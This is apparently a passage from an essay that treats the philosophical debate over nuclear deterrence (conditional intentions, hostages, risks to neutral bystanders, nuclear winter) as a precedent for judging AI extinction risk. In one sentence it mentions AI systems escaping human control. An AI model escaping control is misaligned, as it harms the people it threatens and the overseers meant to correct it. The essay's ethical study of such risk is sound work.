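# Nuclear deterrence as a precedent for judging AI extinction risk in nonconsequentialist ethics

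## Nuclear deterrence, the people it endangers and the terms of the moral debate

Nuclear deterrence is the practice of preventing attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on it during the Cold War, and nine states have nuclear weapons today. In the late 1970s and the 1980s, philosophers argued over whether the practice wrongs the people it endangers, even if nobody fires a weapon. They were debating a case of risk imposition, which is any act or policy that raises another person's chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. The possibility that advanced AI will kill everyone raises a similar question, which the older debate may help to answer if the two risks are alike in the respects that matter.

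### How deterrence works

A deterring state needs weapons that would survive a first strike, an attack that aims to destroy its arsenal before it can launch. Missile submarines serve this purpose because nobody can reliably find them at sea. The state also needs its adversary to believe that it might retaliate. Suppose the adversary would gain $G$ from attacking, would lose $L$ if the state retaliated, and puts the probability of retaliation at $p$. On the simplest account, the adversary holds back when $pL > G$.

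Since $L$ may be the loss of a whole society, a small $p$ can be enough to deter. The political scientist Joseph Nye (2023) draws this lesson from the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 in *Nuclear Ethics Revisited*. The United States had massive nuclear superiority, but the slightest prospect of nuclear war still deterred President Kennedy.

The probability of use may be small, but it cannot be zero, because a threat would not deter an adversary who was certain that no weapon would ever be launched. Deterrence needs some prospect of use, yet whatever raises that prospect also makes catastrophe more likely. Nye calls this the usability paradox. The prospect need not come from a deliberate plan. The strategist Thomas Schelling wrote of a threat that leaves something to chance, where neither side wants to launch and both know that a crisis could get out of control. If a government drove the risk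 towards zero, its nuclear weapons would do less to discourage conventional war, because that benefit depends on the risk.

How much risk builds up over time is disputed. If the chance of nuclear war were a constant $q$ each year, independent of earlier years, the chance of at least one war in $n$ years would be $1-(1-q)^n$. At 1 percent a year, that is 63 percent in a century. Nye objects that the years are not independent, because the fright of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962 made war less likely in 1963. This is a fair reply to the claim that nuclear war is inevitable. It is weaker against purely accidental war, which even Nye allows might be independent from year to year, like coin flips. It also assumes that leaders will keep learning from near misses.

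Strategists also distinguish countervalue strikes, which hit cities and industry, from counterforce strikes, which hit missile silos, airfields, naval bases and command posts. In *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, the astronomer Carl Sagan (1983) gave reasons to doubt that this distinction would hold in a real war. Many military targets are in or near cities, above all in Europe, and the industry that supports a war effort is almost by definition urban. The two superpowers together had close to 50,000 warheads at the time, while the world had fewer than 2,500 cities of over 100,000 people. Nye grants that aiming at forces may spare more civilians than the 1950s threats against whole cities, but worries that small weapons built for this purpose come to look usable. The two policies still differ morally, because a threat against cities depends on endangering the civilians who live there,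 while the deaths of civilians near a missile silo do not serve the purpose of the strike.

### Four groups at risk

Nuclear deterrence threatens the adversary's civilians most directly. Under a countervalue policy, each of them is a hostage, meaning that the threat works by exposing them to harm. Sagan reported estimates that a major nuclear exchange that included cities would immediately kill between several hundred million and 1.1 billion people and seriously injure a comparable number.

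Nuclear deterrence is meant to protect the deterring state's own civilians, but it also makes their country a target. In *The Ethics of the Bomb*, the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong (1990) describes how defenders of deterrence saw these civilians' choice. Keeping the weapons brings a lesser risk of a greater harm, nuclear war, while giving them up brings a greater risk of a lesser harm, which was Soviet domination. These civilians at least stand to benefit from the policy that endangers them, and in a democracy they have some say in it.

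People in neutral and non-nuclear states mostly have neither. They are bystanders in the sense that the risk they face is a side effect, and exposing them to it serves no purpose for the states that create it. Japan has no nuclear weapons but is covered by an American guarantee, so its citizens receive some of the protection. Citizens of a state with no such ally get whatever general peace deterrence brings, but no promise of defence.

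The last group is future people. Sagan assumed a static population, lifetimes of about 100 years and ten million more years of survival for the species, which gives some 500 trillion future people. On that count, extinction is about a million times worse than a war that kills hundreds of millions. Nye declines to add up the interests of unknown people. He holds that the living owe their successors roughly equal access to goods such as life and liberty, which requires a high chance of survival but not zero risk. The disagreement matters for any theory that starts from the complaints of individuals, because it is hard to see how people who never come to exist could have complaints.

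### Nuclear winter and the neutral states

Two papers published together in December 1983 gave reason to think that a nuclear war could endanger neutral populations through its effects on the climate. Before then, it was possible to think that they would suffer mainly from the economic aftermath. In the first paper, *Nuclear winter*, Turco, Toon, Ackerman and colleagues (1983) used models built for volcanic eruptions to follow the dust and smoke from nuclear explosions and the fires they start. The smoke absorbs sunlight, which warms the air around it and leaves the ground dark and cold. They found that many wars of several thousand megatons (a megaton is the explosive force of a million tons of TNT) could reduce light to a few percent of normal and land temperatures to between −15 and −25 °C. As little as 100 megatons over major cities could bring months of frost, and Sagan, a co-author,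 noted that this was under 1 percent of the strategic arsenals. The heated clouds could also carry smoke and radioactivity from the Northern Hemisphere to the Southern.

In the companion paper, *Long-term biological consequences of nuclear war*, Ehrlich, Harwell, Raven and colleagues (1983) expected severe consequences even in places that no weapon hit, and concluded that human extinction "cannot be excluded". Sagan pointed out that countries with no part in the conflict, such as India, Brazil, Nigeria or Saudi Arabia, could collapse without a single bomb falling on them. Their survival now depended on the prudence of governments that had no particular obligations to them and that their citizens could not vote out.

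Large studies later in the 1980s softened the most extreme freezing predictions but kept the general picture, according to Andrew Ross's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (2025). Arsenals have also shrunk. In *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a National Academies report commissioned by the US Congress, an expert committee observes that many earlier studies assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, whereas its own largest scenario involves 2,000. The committee gives no death toll or temperature forecast because it considers too many links between explosion and famine too uncertain.

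One of those links is how high the smoke rises. Rain and settling remove soot from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot in the stratosphere can stay for years. Ross explains that researchers largely agree that a great deal of soot in the stratosphere would cool the planet, but disagree about how much would get there. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies have tended to expect severe effects, while those at the US weapons laboratories have tended to doubt them. Ross attributes these doubts partly to the laboratories' interests, which may be right but does not settle how high smoke rises from a burning city.

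Current models usually assume that a war between India and Pakistan would produce 5 million tonnes of soot, and one between the United States and Russia 150 million. Cooling would begin within weeks, peak after two or three years and affect both hemispheres, according to *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*. Gutierrez (2026), in *El devastador número de muertes que provocaría una guerra nuclear mundial*, cites an estimate from the journal *Nature Food* that a global nuclear war could leave more than 5 billion people without enough to eat. *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), CISAC's notice for a lecture by Brian Toon, who co-wrote the 1983 climate paper, gives a range of fatality estimates from zero to the whole population of the Earth. An independent United Nations panel is due to report in 2027, according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*.

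Le Page (2026), in *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer*, reports modelling in which this regional war harms the ozone layer as much as a larger war between the United States and Russia. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that the same regional war would cause thousands of extra skin cancer deaths in the United States, China and Russia alone. Other countries' nuclear deterrence can therefore endanger citizens of the great nuclear powers as bystanders.

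The danger to people in neutral states depends only partly on how much smoke a nuclear war would produce. Sagan pointed out that large numbers of them would starve even in ordinary weather, because most of the world's grain exports come from the latitudes where the war would take place. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* extends the point to a limited exchange today, which could sharply raise food prices and bring down water and power systems far from any explosion. The claim that deterrence puts bystanders at grave risk can therefore hold even if the soot estimate is low, but the claim that it puts the species at risk depends on a high estimate.

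### The moral terms

Consequentialists judge an act by its outcomes alone, while nonconsequentialists hold that whether an act is right also depends on other things. Nye illustrates the difference with a case in which you are holding a suspected thief and come to believe he is innocent, but could still send him to prison to deter others. A nonconsequentialist can call this wrong however many thefts it prevents.

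Deontology is nonconsequentialist ethics built on duties and constraints, such as the constraint against killing innocent people. In a case from Sinnott-Armstrong, most people think that I may not kill an innocent third person to stop somebody else from killing me. Many deontologists also accept the doctrine of double effect, under which a harm that would be forbidden as an end or a means may be permissible as a proportionate side effect. Under this doctrine, a pilot who foresees that bombing a munitions factory will kill some neighbours may still be permitted to bomb it, but may not bomb the neighbours to frighten the workforce, even if the same number would die.

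Contractualism holds that an act is wrong if some individual could reasonably reject the principles that would allow it. For example, a family could reasonably reject a principle that let a factory poison their only well to make its paint slightly cheaper, even if millions of buyers each saved a penny.

Contractualists have to decide when to measure people's objections to a risky policy. An ex ante complaint is an individual's objection measured by that person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. If a vaccine removes a one-in-a-thousand risk of death and adds a one-in-a-million risk, nobody has an ex ante complaint against it, although it will probably kill about ten people if ten million take it. It is natural to measure objections to deterrence this way, because the harm has not happened and may never happen.

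Two further tests come from the just-war tradition, which goes back to Augustine's attempt to say when a Christian may kill. Discrimination forbids attacks aimed at noncombatants, such as shelling a market. Proportionality forbids harm that is excessive for the good an attack can achieve, such as flattening a town to destroy one truck, even if the truck is a legitimate target. A countervalue strike is obviously hard to reconcile with discrimination. For a counterforce strike, proportionality is the greater problem. Sagan thought a 3,000-megaton war would probably wipe out American grain production even if the warheads were aimed only at military targets.

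Both tests govern the use of weapons, but a successful deterrent is never used. The philosophers' main problem was whether such tests apply to threats, plans and risks.

### The debate in dates

Catholic philosophers, including Elizabeth Anscombe, had argued against nuclear threats as early as 1961. The later debate usually starts from Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). Gregory Kavka's "Some Paradoxes of Deterrence" (1978) dealt with conditional intentions, such as the intention to retaliate if attacked. Douglas Lackey's "Missiles and Morals" (1982) assessed deterrence on utilitarian grounds. In 1983 the US Catholic bishops issued *The Challenge of Peace*, a pastoral letter that accepted deterrence only on strict conditions.

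By then the debate had spread beyond universities. Soviet troops were in Afghanistan, American and Soviet leaders held no summit until 1985, and millions of people marched for a freeze on new weapons. In April 1985 the journal *Ethics* published a symposium in which philosophers debated strategists. In it, Jeff McMahan examined what he called the Deontologist's Argument, that deterrence is wrong because it requires a conditional intention to do wrong. *Social Philosophy and Policy* published an issue on the topic that autumn.

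Walzer, Kavka, Lackey and the bishops all published before the nuclear winter papers, when the foreign civilians most plainly in danger were the adversary's. Later writers could draw on the new findings, and *Is Nuclear Deterrence Ethical?* (1986) cites both papers.

### What a precedent carries over

AI extinction risk is the chance that advanced AI causes the death of all humans. It covers both deliberate misuse, such as making bioweapons, and systems that escape human control without anyone wanting them to. *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100* (Benton, 2026) reports that a Lancet commission counted deliberate misuse under one of its two gravest threats to health, the other being nuclear war.

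Nuclear deterrence and AI might both kill everyone, but that alone does not make one a precedent for the other. To use a precedent is to take a verdict that seems sound in one case and apply it to another. In ethics, a verdict has only the force of the reason for it, so it carries over only if the feature that justified it is present in the new case. A kidnapper who holds a child for ransom and a driver who speeds past a school both endanger children. The kidnapper does wrong partly because he uses a child to put pressure on the parents, which the driver does not do. The driver may still be doing wrong, but for a different reason, which the kidnapping case does not provide.

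So the verdict on deterrence matters less than the reasons for it. If deterrence is wrong because it involves a conditional intention to kill civilians, the verdict may not apply to a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models, since it may have no such intention. If deterrence is wrong because it puts people in neutral states at risk of death for the sake of other people's security, that reason would count against any policy with the same structure, whether or not anyone intends harm. Similarly, someone who accepts deterrence because disarmament would invite attack can defend a frontier developer on the same grounds only if holding back from AI would leave people facing a comparable danger.

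## Deciding whether the wrong lies in the intention, the use of hostages or the risk

A state that practises nuclear deterrence intends to retaliate against an attack, uses the adversary's civilians as hostages and creates a risk of nuclear war. Any of these might make the policy wrong, and the same objection applies to other conduct only if it shares the feature at fault. If that feature is the use of hostages, for instance, the objection applies only to those who endanger some people to put pressure on others.

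Real deterrence policies combine the intention, the use of hostages and the risk, so philosophers invented cases that separate them. They can also ask what a citizen of a neutral state could complain about, such as a farmer in Brazil whose crops would fail if smoke from a nuclear war in the Northern Hemisphere blocked the sun. A policy can be wrong without wronging her, just as a man who plots to poison his aunt does wrong but gives his aunt's dentist no grievance. If a feature makes deterrence wrong but gives the farmer no grievance, it doesn't help explain what is wrong with endangering everyone.

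### The Deontologist's Argument

McMahan (1985), in *Deterrence and Deontology*, breaks the argument into three claims:

1. It would be wrong to use nuclear weapons in the ways that a state has to threaten in order to deter.
2. It is wrong to intend, even conditionally, to do what it would be wrong to do. This is the Wrongful Intentions Principle.
3. Any credible policy of nuclear deterrence rests on a conditional intention to use the weapons.

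If all three are true, nuclear deterrence is wrong even if it works perfectly. McMahan opposed nuclear deterrence but thought this was a bad argument against it.

The first claim may have exceptions, because a few uses of nuclear weapons might pass the just-war tests. Anthony Kenny (1985), in *The Logic of Deterrence*, allows that in principle a state could use them to intercept missiles or destroy submarines, or could explode one over empty land as a warning. But nobody thinks that these threats alone would deter a superpower. A larger strike on industry, transport and military command might deter one, but could still kill millions of civilians. Kenny points to Operation Square Leg, a British government exercise which assumed that bombs hit five targets around the edge of London and none fell on the centre. Even so, an estimated 5 million people in the London area would have died within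 two months. McMahan adds that a limited strike frightens an adversary mainly because it might escalate. So the first claim looks sound for most threats large enough to deter a superpower.

Some firm judgments support the Wrongful Intentions Principle. *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (Kavka 1978), which goes on to attack the principle, describes a would-be murderer whose victim dies of a heart attack before the murderer can act. Most people would think no better of the would-be murderer for that. Making the intention conditional does not seem to make it much less wrong. Someone who resolves to kill his neighbour at the next insult is about as bad if the neighbour happens to stay polite. New Oxford Review's *Thou Shalt Not Do Nuclear Murder, Nor Intend To* gives the example of a bank robber who takes a hostage. He too has only a conditional intention, and he may sincerely hope that everyone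 cooperates.

McMahan rejects two other ways to support the principle. The first is that an intention is wrong because it makes the wrongful act more likely. But then the overall chance of a bad outcome is what matters, and a deterrent intention might lower it. The second is that such intentions corrupt the people who have them. McMahan finds this bizarre because it treats President Reagan and Mrs Thatcher as victims of a policy whose main victims would be the people it killed if it failed. The defender of the argument therefore has to say that the intention is wrong in itself.

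### Kavka's special deterrent situation

Kavka had already denied this. He described a "special deterrent situation", in which a defender reasonably and correctly believes four things. First, to prevent a terrible and unjust attack, the defender probably must intend to harm innocent people if attacked. Second, this intention would very likely deter the attack. Third, the attack and the retaliation would both do enormous harm, with the retaliation doing roughly as much as the attack or less. Fourth, if the attack came anyway, the defender would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

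A little arithmetic shows why the intention is attractive. Let $a$ be the chance of attack without it and $b$ the chance with it. Let the attack do harm $H$, and let retaliation, which is then certain to follow, do further harm $R$. Forming the intention lowers the expected harm when

$$b(H+R) < aH.$$

If retaliation would do as much harm as the attack, the intention to retaliate must cut the chance of attack by more than half to lower the expected harm. A fall from 10 percent to 1 percent would be more than enough.

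Kavka assumed only that one should do the most useful thing when a disaster threatens, people would otherwise suffer serious injustice, and the act carries at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil. He did not assume that expected harm always decides what is right. Even someone who thinks it is always wrong to kill innocent people deliberately could accept his assumption, because it permits a small risk of such killing, not the killing itself. On this assumption, the defender should form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out.

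This sounds absurd, and Kavka explains it by arguing that deterrent intentions are unusual. Most intentions matter only because of the acts they lead to. A deterrent intention also has what he calls autonomous effects, which do not depend on anyone carrying it out. Above all, it affects what the adversary does. The defender wants to have the intention but need not want to retaliate.

In his later book, *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, Kavka gives a non-military example. Somebody who can read your intentions offers to pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you very sick for a day. You have an excellent reason to form the intention, but once you have been paid, you have no reason to drink the toxin.

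It may also be impossible to form such an intention just by deciding to. A rational and good defender sees conclusive reasons not to retaliate, so she cannot sincerely plan to do it. She would have to turn herself into someone who could, perhaps through re-education that left her vengeful. Kavka drew two further paradoxes from this: being good can prevent a person from doing what is right, and it can be right to corrupt oneself. He found these conclusions unpalatable despite the arguments for them.

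In his book, Kavka describes the problem as a choice among three propositions that cannot all be true: that retaliation would be wrong, that it is permissible to form the intention to retaliate, and the Wrongful Intentions Principle. David Gauthier rejected the equivalent of the first, arguing that if it is rational to form the intention, it is rational to carry it out. Kavka replied that if an eccentric billionaire made people rich for having an irrational trait, the trait would still be irrational. He instead restricted the Wrongful Intentions Principle so that it does not apply when an intention's autonomous effects are good enough to outweigh the expected harm of carrying it out. He still granted that there is something morally wrong with the intention and with the character of anyone who has it, but denied that forming it must be wrong.

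### Kenny's and Dworkin's replies

Kenny thinks that an intention to do wrong is still wrong when it is conditional. It is permissible to intend to imprison someone if a court convicts him, but only because it is permissible to imprison people after a conviction. If an act is wrong in all circumstances, it is also wrong to intend to do it in certain circumstances.

Kenny thinks that deterrers intend to commit murder even if they expect never to act. He endorses Bishop B. C. Butler's argument that nobody can intend to respond to a situation he is certain will never arise. If deterrence were certain to succeed, deterrers would therefore have no intention to retaliate, but it is not certain, so they do have one. Kavka answers that success need only be likely enough, given what is at stake, and that Kenny offers no reason to demand certainty. Kavka is right on this point, but his answer will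 not persuade Kenny, who thinks that the prohibition on murder already settles what a person may plan. Kavka instead treats forming the plan as a separate act to be judged partly by its own effects.

Kenny also answers those who think it precious to worry about states of mind when millions of lives are at stake. An American president would have less than 30 minutes to respond to an intercontinental missile, and commanders in Europe might have ten. Nobody would have time to think again, so the attitudes people had formed in peacetime would be decisive. This is a good reason to care about attitudes, but it is a point about risk, because it depends on the attitudes making the killing more likely. Kenny does not rest his case on it. Before he turns to the dangers of the policy, he says that someone who would retaliate after deterrence had failed has "murder in his heart".

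In *Nuclear Intentions*, Gerald Dworkin (1985) defends the importance of intention differently. He thinks intentions matter because they show how other people's interests enter into an agent's reasoning. He compares two imaginary devices that each turn back half of all incoming missiles. The "autoretaliator", an idea he takes from Kavka, sends them to enemy cities its owner chose in advance. The "bounce-back" device returns each missile to its launch site, and many of these sites are near cities.

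The two devices might kill the same number of civilians, but only the autoretaliator's owner has a plan that requires civilians to be in danger. If the enemy moved its people out of the cities, that owner would have to find a new way to endanger them, or the threat would be empty. The owner of the bounce-back device would not have to change anything if the enemy moved its missiles into the desert. Dworkin concludes that only the bounce-back device is permissible.

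Kavka objects that this difference bears on the owners' values and not on whether they act permissibly. If dynamite is about to explode in your room, you may throw it out of the window even though it could injure people in the street. That seems true, but it does not answer Dworkin, because you would be just as safe if the street were empty. The people outside play no part in your plan, so this is a case of bounce-back.

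### Deterring without the intention

Many defenders of deterrence preferred to attack the third claim, that deterrence requires an intention to use the weapons, by pointing out that leaders might be bluffing. McMahan replies that this helps only if they really are bluffing, and he sees no sign that they are. President Truman destroyed two cities under much less provocation than a nuclear attack. Officers lower in the chain of command must also be ready to fire when ordered, because an adversary would soon discover a bluff that involved every level. And a politician in a democracy could not run for office on a promise to bluff.

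Dworkin disagrees about the officers. In his view, they have a conditional intention to obey their superiors, not a conditional intention to retaliate. This may be fair to an officer who doubts that the order will ever come or does not know the target. It is less convincing for one who trains to launch missiles at cities, and Kenny condemns the policy because of this readiness to massacre on command. Kenny considers the military profession honourable, and is horrified by a strategy that makes such readiness the mark of a good serviceman.

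Leaders might also put off deciding whether to retaliate. Kenny accepts that a deterrent can work if leaders only keep the option open, but he thinks being willing to do wrong is just as bad as intending it. Kavka doubts that the leaders' indecision would remove the intention. He suggests that a nation intends to do something in given circumstances if it has the physical capability, has plans for using it, and would probably carry them out. On this account, a nation can intend to retaliate while its president is still undecided.

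Kavka also considers a policy of retaliating only against military and economic targets far from cities. The adversary could respond by moving those targets into cities. If the leaders adopted the policy in secret, the missile crews and the public would still be supporting what they believed was a threat of unrestricted retaliation. He also worries that a milder threat might fail to deter some future leader who was less afraid of risk, and so could leave enemy civilians in greater danger.

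Dworkin imagines a case of mere possession, in which the United States keeps its whole arsenal and makes clear that it has no plans either way for using it. He finds this problematic to the extent that retaliation remains an option. Kenny explains that possession might still deter because the adversary fears what the weapons could do, whatever their owners have announced. McGeorge Bundy, the former US national security adviser, called this existential deterrence. Although it is hard to see how simply having a power could be immoral, Kenny says that a nation has this power only if particular people are willing to exercise it.

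In *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984), the philosopher David Lewis took another approach, which did not require the deterrer to give up the intention to retaliate. He agreed with Kavka that, in the imaginary case, it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to fulfil. He thought a person who does so is both a benefactor and a fiend, and that we don't need a single verdict on the whole person. But he thought actual nuclear deterrence was nothing like the imaginary case.

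After a large attack, a commander would not know how much of the country was left or what would protect it. A counterattack might destroy missiles that the enemy had not yet fired, stop the war, or do nothing except kill people. Since nobody could know that a counterattack would achieve only vengeance, the commander could intend to strike back only if, and only as far as, it would be right to do so. Lewis thought this intention was frightening enough to deter an attack.

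If Lewis is right, the first claim of the Deontologist's Argument fails, because the threat can rest on a use of nuclear weapons that would be right. Many deontologists could not accept his position, because he thinks that consequences become decisive when the stakes are high enough. He also accepts that the counterattack would massacre vast numbers of people who are themselves the enemy government's victims. A strike on unfired missiles might pass the test of discrimination. But the commander would have almost no information with which to judge whether it was proportionate, and Lewis's argument depends on that ignorance.

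It hardly matters to the farmer in Brazil who wins this debate, because the intention concerns enemy targets, not her. A defender of the Wrongful Intentions Principle could reply that using the weapons would be wrong partly because of what the smoke would do to people like her, so the deterrer does intend an act that would wrong her. But if the president is secretly bluffing, and a false alarm or a disobedient crew could still start the war, the farmer is in danger and surely has a complaint even though the president lacks the intention. If the president had the intention but could not launch, the farmer would have nothing to fear from it. The intention may well make the deterrer a worse person, but it does not seem to be what the farmer would object to.

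### Hostages and bystanders

The hostage objection at least starts with someone whom the policy endangers. A hostage-taker threatens one person to control another, and nuclear deterrence has the same structure because it endangers civilians to control their government. Steven Lee's contribution to the 1985 *Ethics* symposium was about this objection. *Morality and Paradoxical Deterrence* (Lee 1985), his second paper of that year, describes a family of paradoxes like Kavka's. For example, it seems rational to threaten nuclear retaliation that it would not be rational to carry out, yet in such situations it is not rational to threaten what it would not be rational to do. The hostage objection does not depend on solving these paradoxes.

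This also distinguishes nuclear deterrence from the deterrence of crime, which threatens the people who might commit the crime. Dworkin imagines fining drunk drivers to pay the medical bills of accident victims. The fines seem fair because a driver can avoid them by staying sober, has no right to drive drunk and has been warned. A child in Moscow in 1985 could do nothing to avoid nuclear retaliation, because she had no say in the decision to attack.

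In the best-known illustration, from the theologian Paul Ramsey, nobody dies on the roads one holiday weekend because every driver has found a baby tied to the car's front bumper. The drivers are so careful that no baby is harmed. Ramsey thought this would be no way to regulate traffic, even if it worked perfectly, because it uses the babies as a mere means of restraining the drivers.

In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer thinks the example misses something. Nobody would tolerate babies on bumpers, but most people accepted nuclear deterrence with little protest. His explanation is that deterrence does not restrain its hostages, who go to work and bring up their families as usual. He contrasts them with the French civilians whom German officers forced to ride on military trains during the Franco-Prussian War to discourage sabotage. Because deterrence neither confines nor injures anyone, he thinks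 it cannot be condemned for what it actually does to its hostages. Hendrickson notes in *In Defense of Realism* that Walzer reluctantly accepted deterrence even though it rested on a threat to destroy millions of noncombatants.

Walzer is probably right about why people find deterrence easy to live with, but it is less clear that he has answered Ramsey. Suppose that each baby sleeps through the journey in a comfortable padded seat on the bumper and never learns of it. Nobody would think this acceptable, so the ropes cannot be the main problem. The remaining objection is that someone has put the babies at risk to influence the drivers. The risk is essential to this objection, because if the drivers were fooled by lifelike dolls instead, no child would have anything to complain about.

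Dworkin thinks that using people as hostages is a special wrong, in addition to the risk it imposes. We allow cars although they kill pedestrians, but we would not accept an institution that deliberately killed as many people to obtain its benefits. Kavka replies that we already accept such an institution in the private family. We let families bring up children knowing that some parents will deliberately hurt them and that some of the children will grow up to be violent. But the benefits of family life do not depend on this violence. Everyone would be better off if it stopped, whereas a threat against cities would no longer deter if the people in them were safe. Kavka's example therefore does not quite answer Dworkin, because it shows only that we tolerate institutions in which some people deliberately harm others, not institutions that rely on that harm for their benefits.

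So the people of an enemy city have a complaint that is not only about the size of the risk. Dworkin remarks that even someone who held every citizen of an aggressor nation responsible for its leaders would have to count citizens of other countries as noncombatants, although fallout or nuclear winter might kill them. The farmer is therefore more clearly innocent than the enemy's civilians, but she does not share their complaint, because she is a bystander rather than a hostage. American threats would deter Moscow just as well if she and all her neighbours had a perfect shelter and ten years' supply of food.

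Some reforms would make an adversary's civilians bystanders too, instead of hostages. In *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence*, Scott Sagan (2023) proposes that the United States aim at an adversary's military power and senior leaders rather than its population. The hostage objection would then lose most of its force, but any smoke from the strikes would still reach Brazil and endanger people there.

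The hostage objection offers little to a neutral state, as one of Dworkin's own examples shows. He imagines that the bounce-back device sends the missiles to Switzerland. He permits the device because it does not use anyone's danger as a means, and the Swiss are no less responsible for the attack than the enemy's civilians, so he says he is committed to permitting this as well. He leaves the case for further reflection. The Swiss would presumably object, but they could not object that anyone was using them.

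### McMahan's case for risk

McMahan's criticism of the Deontologist's Argument begins with a dilemma about whether the ban on conditionally intending to use nuclear weapons is absolute. If it is not, good enough consequences could override it. A defender of deterrence can then say that the intention is regrettable but justified by the peace and freedom it protects, and the argument alone no longer settles whether deterrence is wrong.

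McMahan thinks the ban has an absurd implication if it is absolute. The stronger a duty is, the worse it is to break it, and the fewer conditions excuse someone from it. Since nothing excuses a breach of an absolute duty, all breaches of absolute duties must be equally wrong. It would follow that a successful policy of deterrence is as wrong as a nuclear attack. He allows that an absolutist could still call the attack worse or more evil in other respects, just as a hundred murders are worse than one, but would have to say that deterrence and the attack are equally wrong in themselves.

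He adds that the argument's own supporters do not seem to believe this. The American bishops said it was wrong to intend to kill innocent people as part of a deterrent strategy, but declined to call for unilateral disarmament. The British philosopher Barrie Paskins compared the West to a man who is wrong to have an affair but should not end it abruptly, because his mistress might kill herself. Neither the bishops nor Paskins would have agreed to end an actual nuclear massacre gradually.

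Dworkin has a good reply to the dilemma, which is that two acts can both be impermissible without being equally wrong. Firing a revolver at a baby is worse with six bullets in the cylinder than with five, and there is no excuse for either. If that is right, McMahan is wrong to link having no excuse with being equally wrong, and an absolutist can escape the dilemma. The bishops' reluctance to disarm may show only that they were inconsistent.

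McMahan's two imaginary cases raise a stronger objection. In the first, a hostile nuclear power threatens two small countries, Sinceria and Incertia. Neither is a democracy, and only a few people in each control its weapons. The leaders of Sinceria intend to retaliate against any attack. The leaders of Incertia have heard the Deontologist's Argument and have deliberately avoided deciding whether to retaliate, although they know they might do so under pressure. Their adversary senses their doubts, so it is more likely to attack Incertia than Sinceria.

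McMahan gives no figures, but suppose that Sinceria, which would certainly retaliate, has a 1 percent chance of being attacked, and Incertia, which would retaliate half the time, has a 4 percent chance. Then there is a 1 percent chance that Sinceria will use its weapons and a 2 percent chance that Incertia will. Yet the Deontologist's Argument counts only against Sinceria, a result McMahan finds absurd. A deontologist could correctly answer that Incertia may be doing wrong for some other reason, but that reason would have to be the risk.

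In the second case, you are a head of state who would never use nuclear weapons, and nobody else can release them. If you give up deterrence, an implacable enemy will very probably attack. If you keep pretending that you would use the weapons, the chance of attack is negligible, but you have to deceive your own officers, who intend to fire on your command. McMahan thinks it would be your duty to bluff. But on the Deontologist's Argument the policy is wrong, because the officers have the forbidden intention.

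McMahan points out that voters in a democracy stand in the same relation to their leaders as you do to your officers. If you may cause your officers to have the intention because you are not to blame for what they intend, then voters may demand a policy that causes their leaders to have it. The argument would then no longer show that ordinary citizens do wrong in supporting deterrence.

Dworkin agrees that the bluff is permissible, but he can explain this without appealing to risk. You are not prepared to hurt anyone, and in his view your officers intend only to obey. The bluff therefore can't decide between risk and intention, because it removes both. Bounce-back is a better test, since it creates the risk without any intention to kill civilians. Anyone who agrees with Dworkin that bounce-back differs morally from the autoretaliator must give weight to more than the risk. The farmer would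 see no difference between the two if they would produce the same smoke.

McMahan then offers a replacement for the Deontologist's Argument. He keeps the premise that it would be wrong to use nuclear weapons in the ways that deterrence has to threaten. He replaces the Wrongful Intentions Principle with the principle that, other things being equal, it is wrong to risk doing something wrong or to support a policy that carries such a risk, especially if the wrong would be done in one's name or with one's authorisation. His last premise is that any policy of nuclear deterrence that citizens of a democracy could support carries this risk. He concludes that, other things being equal, they should not support one.

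McMahan argues that a person can risk doing something deliberately, even though he could choose not to do it. His example is a man with a violent temper, who risks killing someone when he buys a gun. Kavka had already distinguished the risk of killing by accident from the risk of killing deliberately. A person who speeds to hospital with a sick passenger deliberately takes the first risk, while a mild young man who joins a violent gang takes the second, because the gang may change him. A state that builds a nuclear arsenal and trains crews to fire it takes both risks.

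This argument has more plausible implications for the imaginary cases. Sinceria and Incertia both do wrong unless something justifies the risk, and the head of state is permitted to bluff. McMahan admits that it still has the odd implication that the citizens of the bluffing leader's country could not rightly support the policy, because they do not know it is a bluff.

Consequences still matter to this argument, because almost anything a state does carries some risk of later wrongdoing. An ordinary army or police force might commit a massacre, but it does not follow that having one is wrong. A rule against risking wrongdoing therefore has to allow for how likely the wrong is, how grave it would be and what would happen otherwise. McMahan accepts this, and says that the constraint may be overridden if abandoning deterrence would have very much worse expected consequences, which is a lesser-evil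 justification. Kavka reaches a similar point from the other side when he says that setting up an automatic retaliator is wrong only if the risk is unjustified.

McMahan still regards the argument as deontological, because it concerns what we do and not simply what happens. It implies that citizens should not risk using nuclear weapons themselves, but it does not require them to minimise the chance that anyone will use them. If American disarmament made a Soviet attack on China more likely, for example, that would count only as one of the consequences that might override the constraint, not as a risk of American wrongdoing.

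This is a natural way for an American voter to think, but it only partly fits the farmer's complaint. Smoke from Soviet missiles would ruin her crops as surely as smoke from American ones. McMahan's principle describes the risk that somebody launches them deliberately, but she has no reason to care whether a launch is deliberate. Some of the danger comes from events that nobody would choose, since the threatener does not fully control the final decision, as Weiner (2023) recalls from Schelling.

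To cover her case, the principle would have to apply to exposing people to a risk of death, whether or not the death would be deliberate and whoever else helped cause it. It has to be even more tolerant than McMahan's, since a lorry driver who passes her farm also exposes her to some risk of death. Whether she has a complaint against the nuclear states must then depend on how great the risk is, what it is for and how safe she would be without it.

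## Testing whether a risk to bystanders is fair

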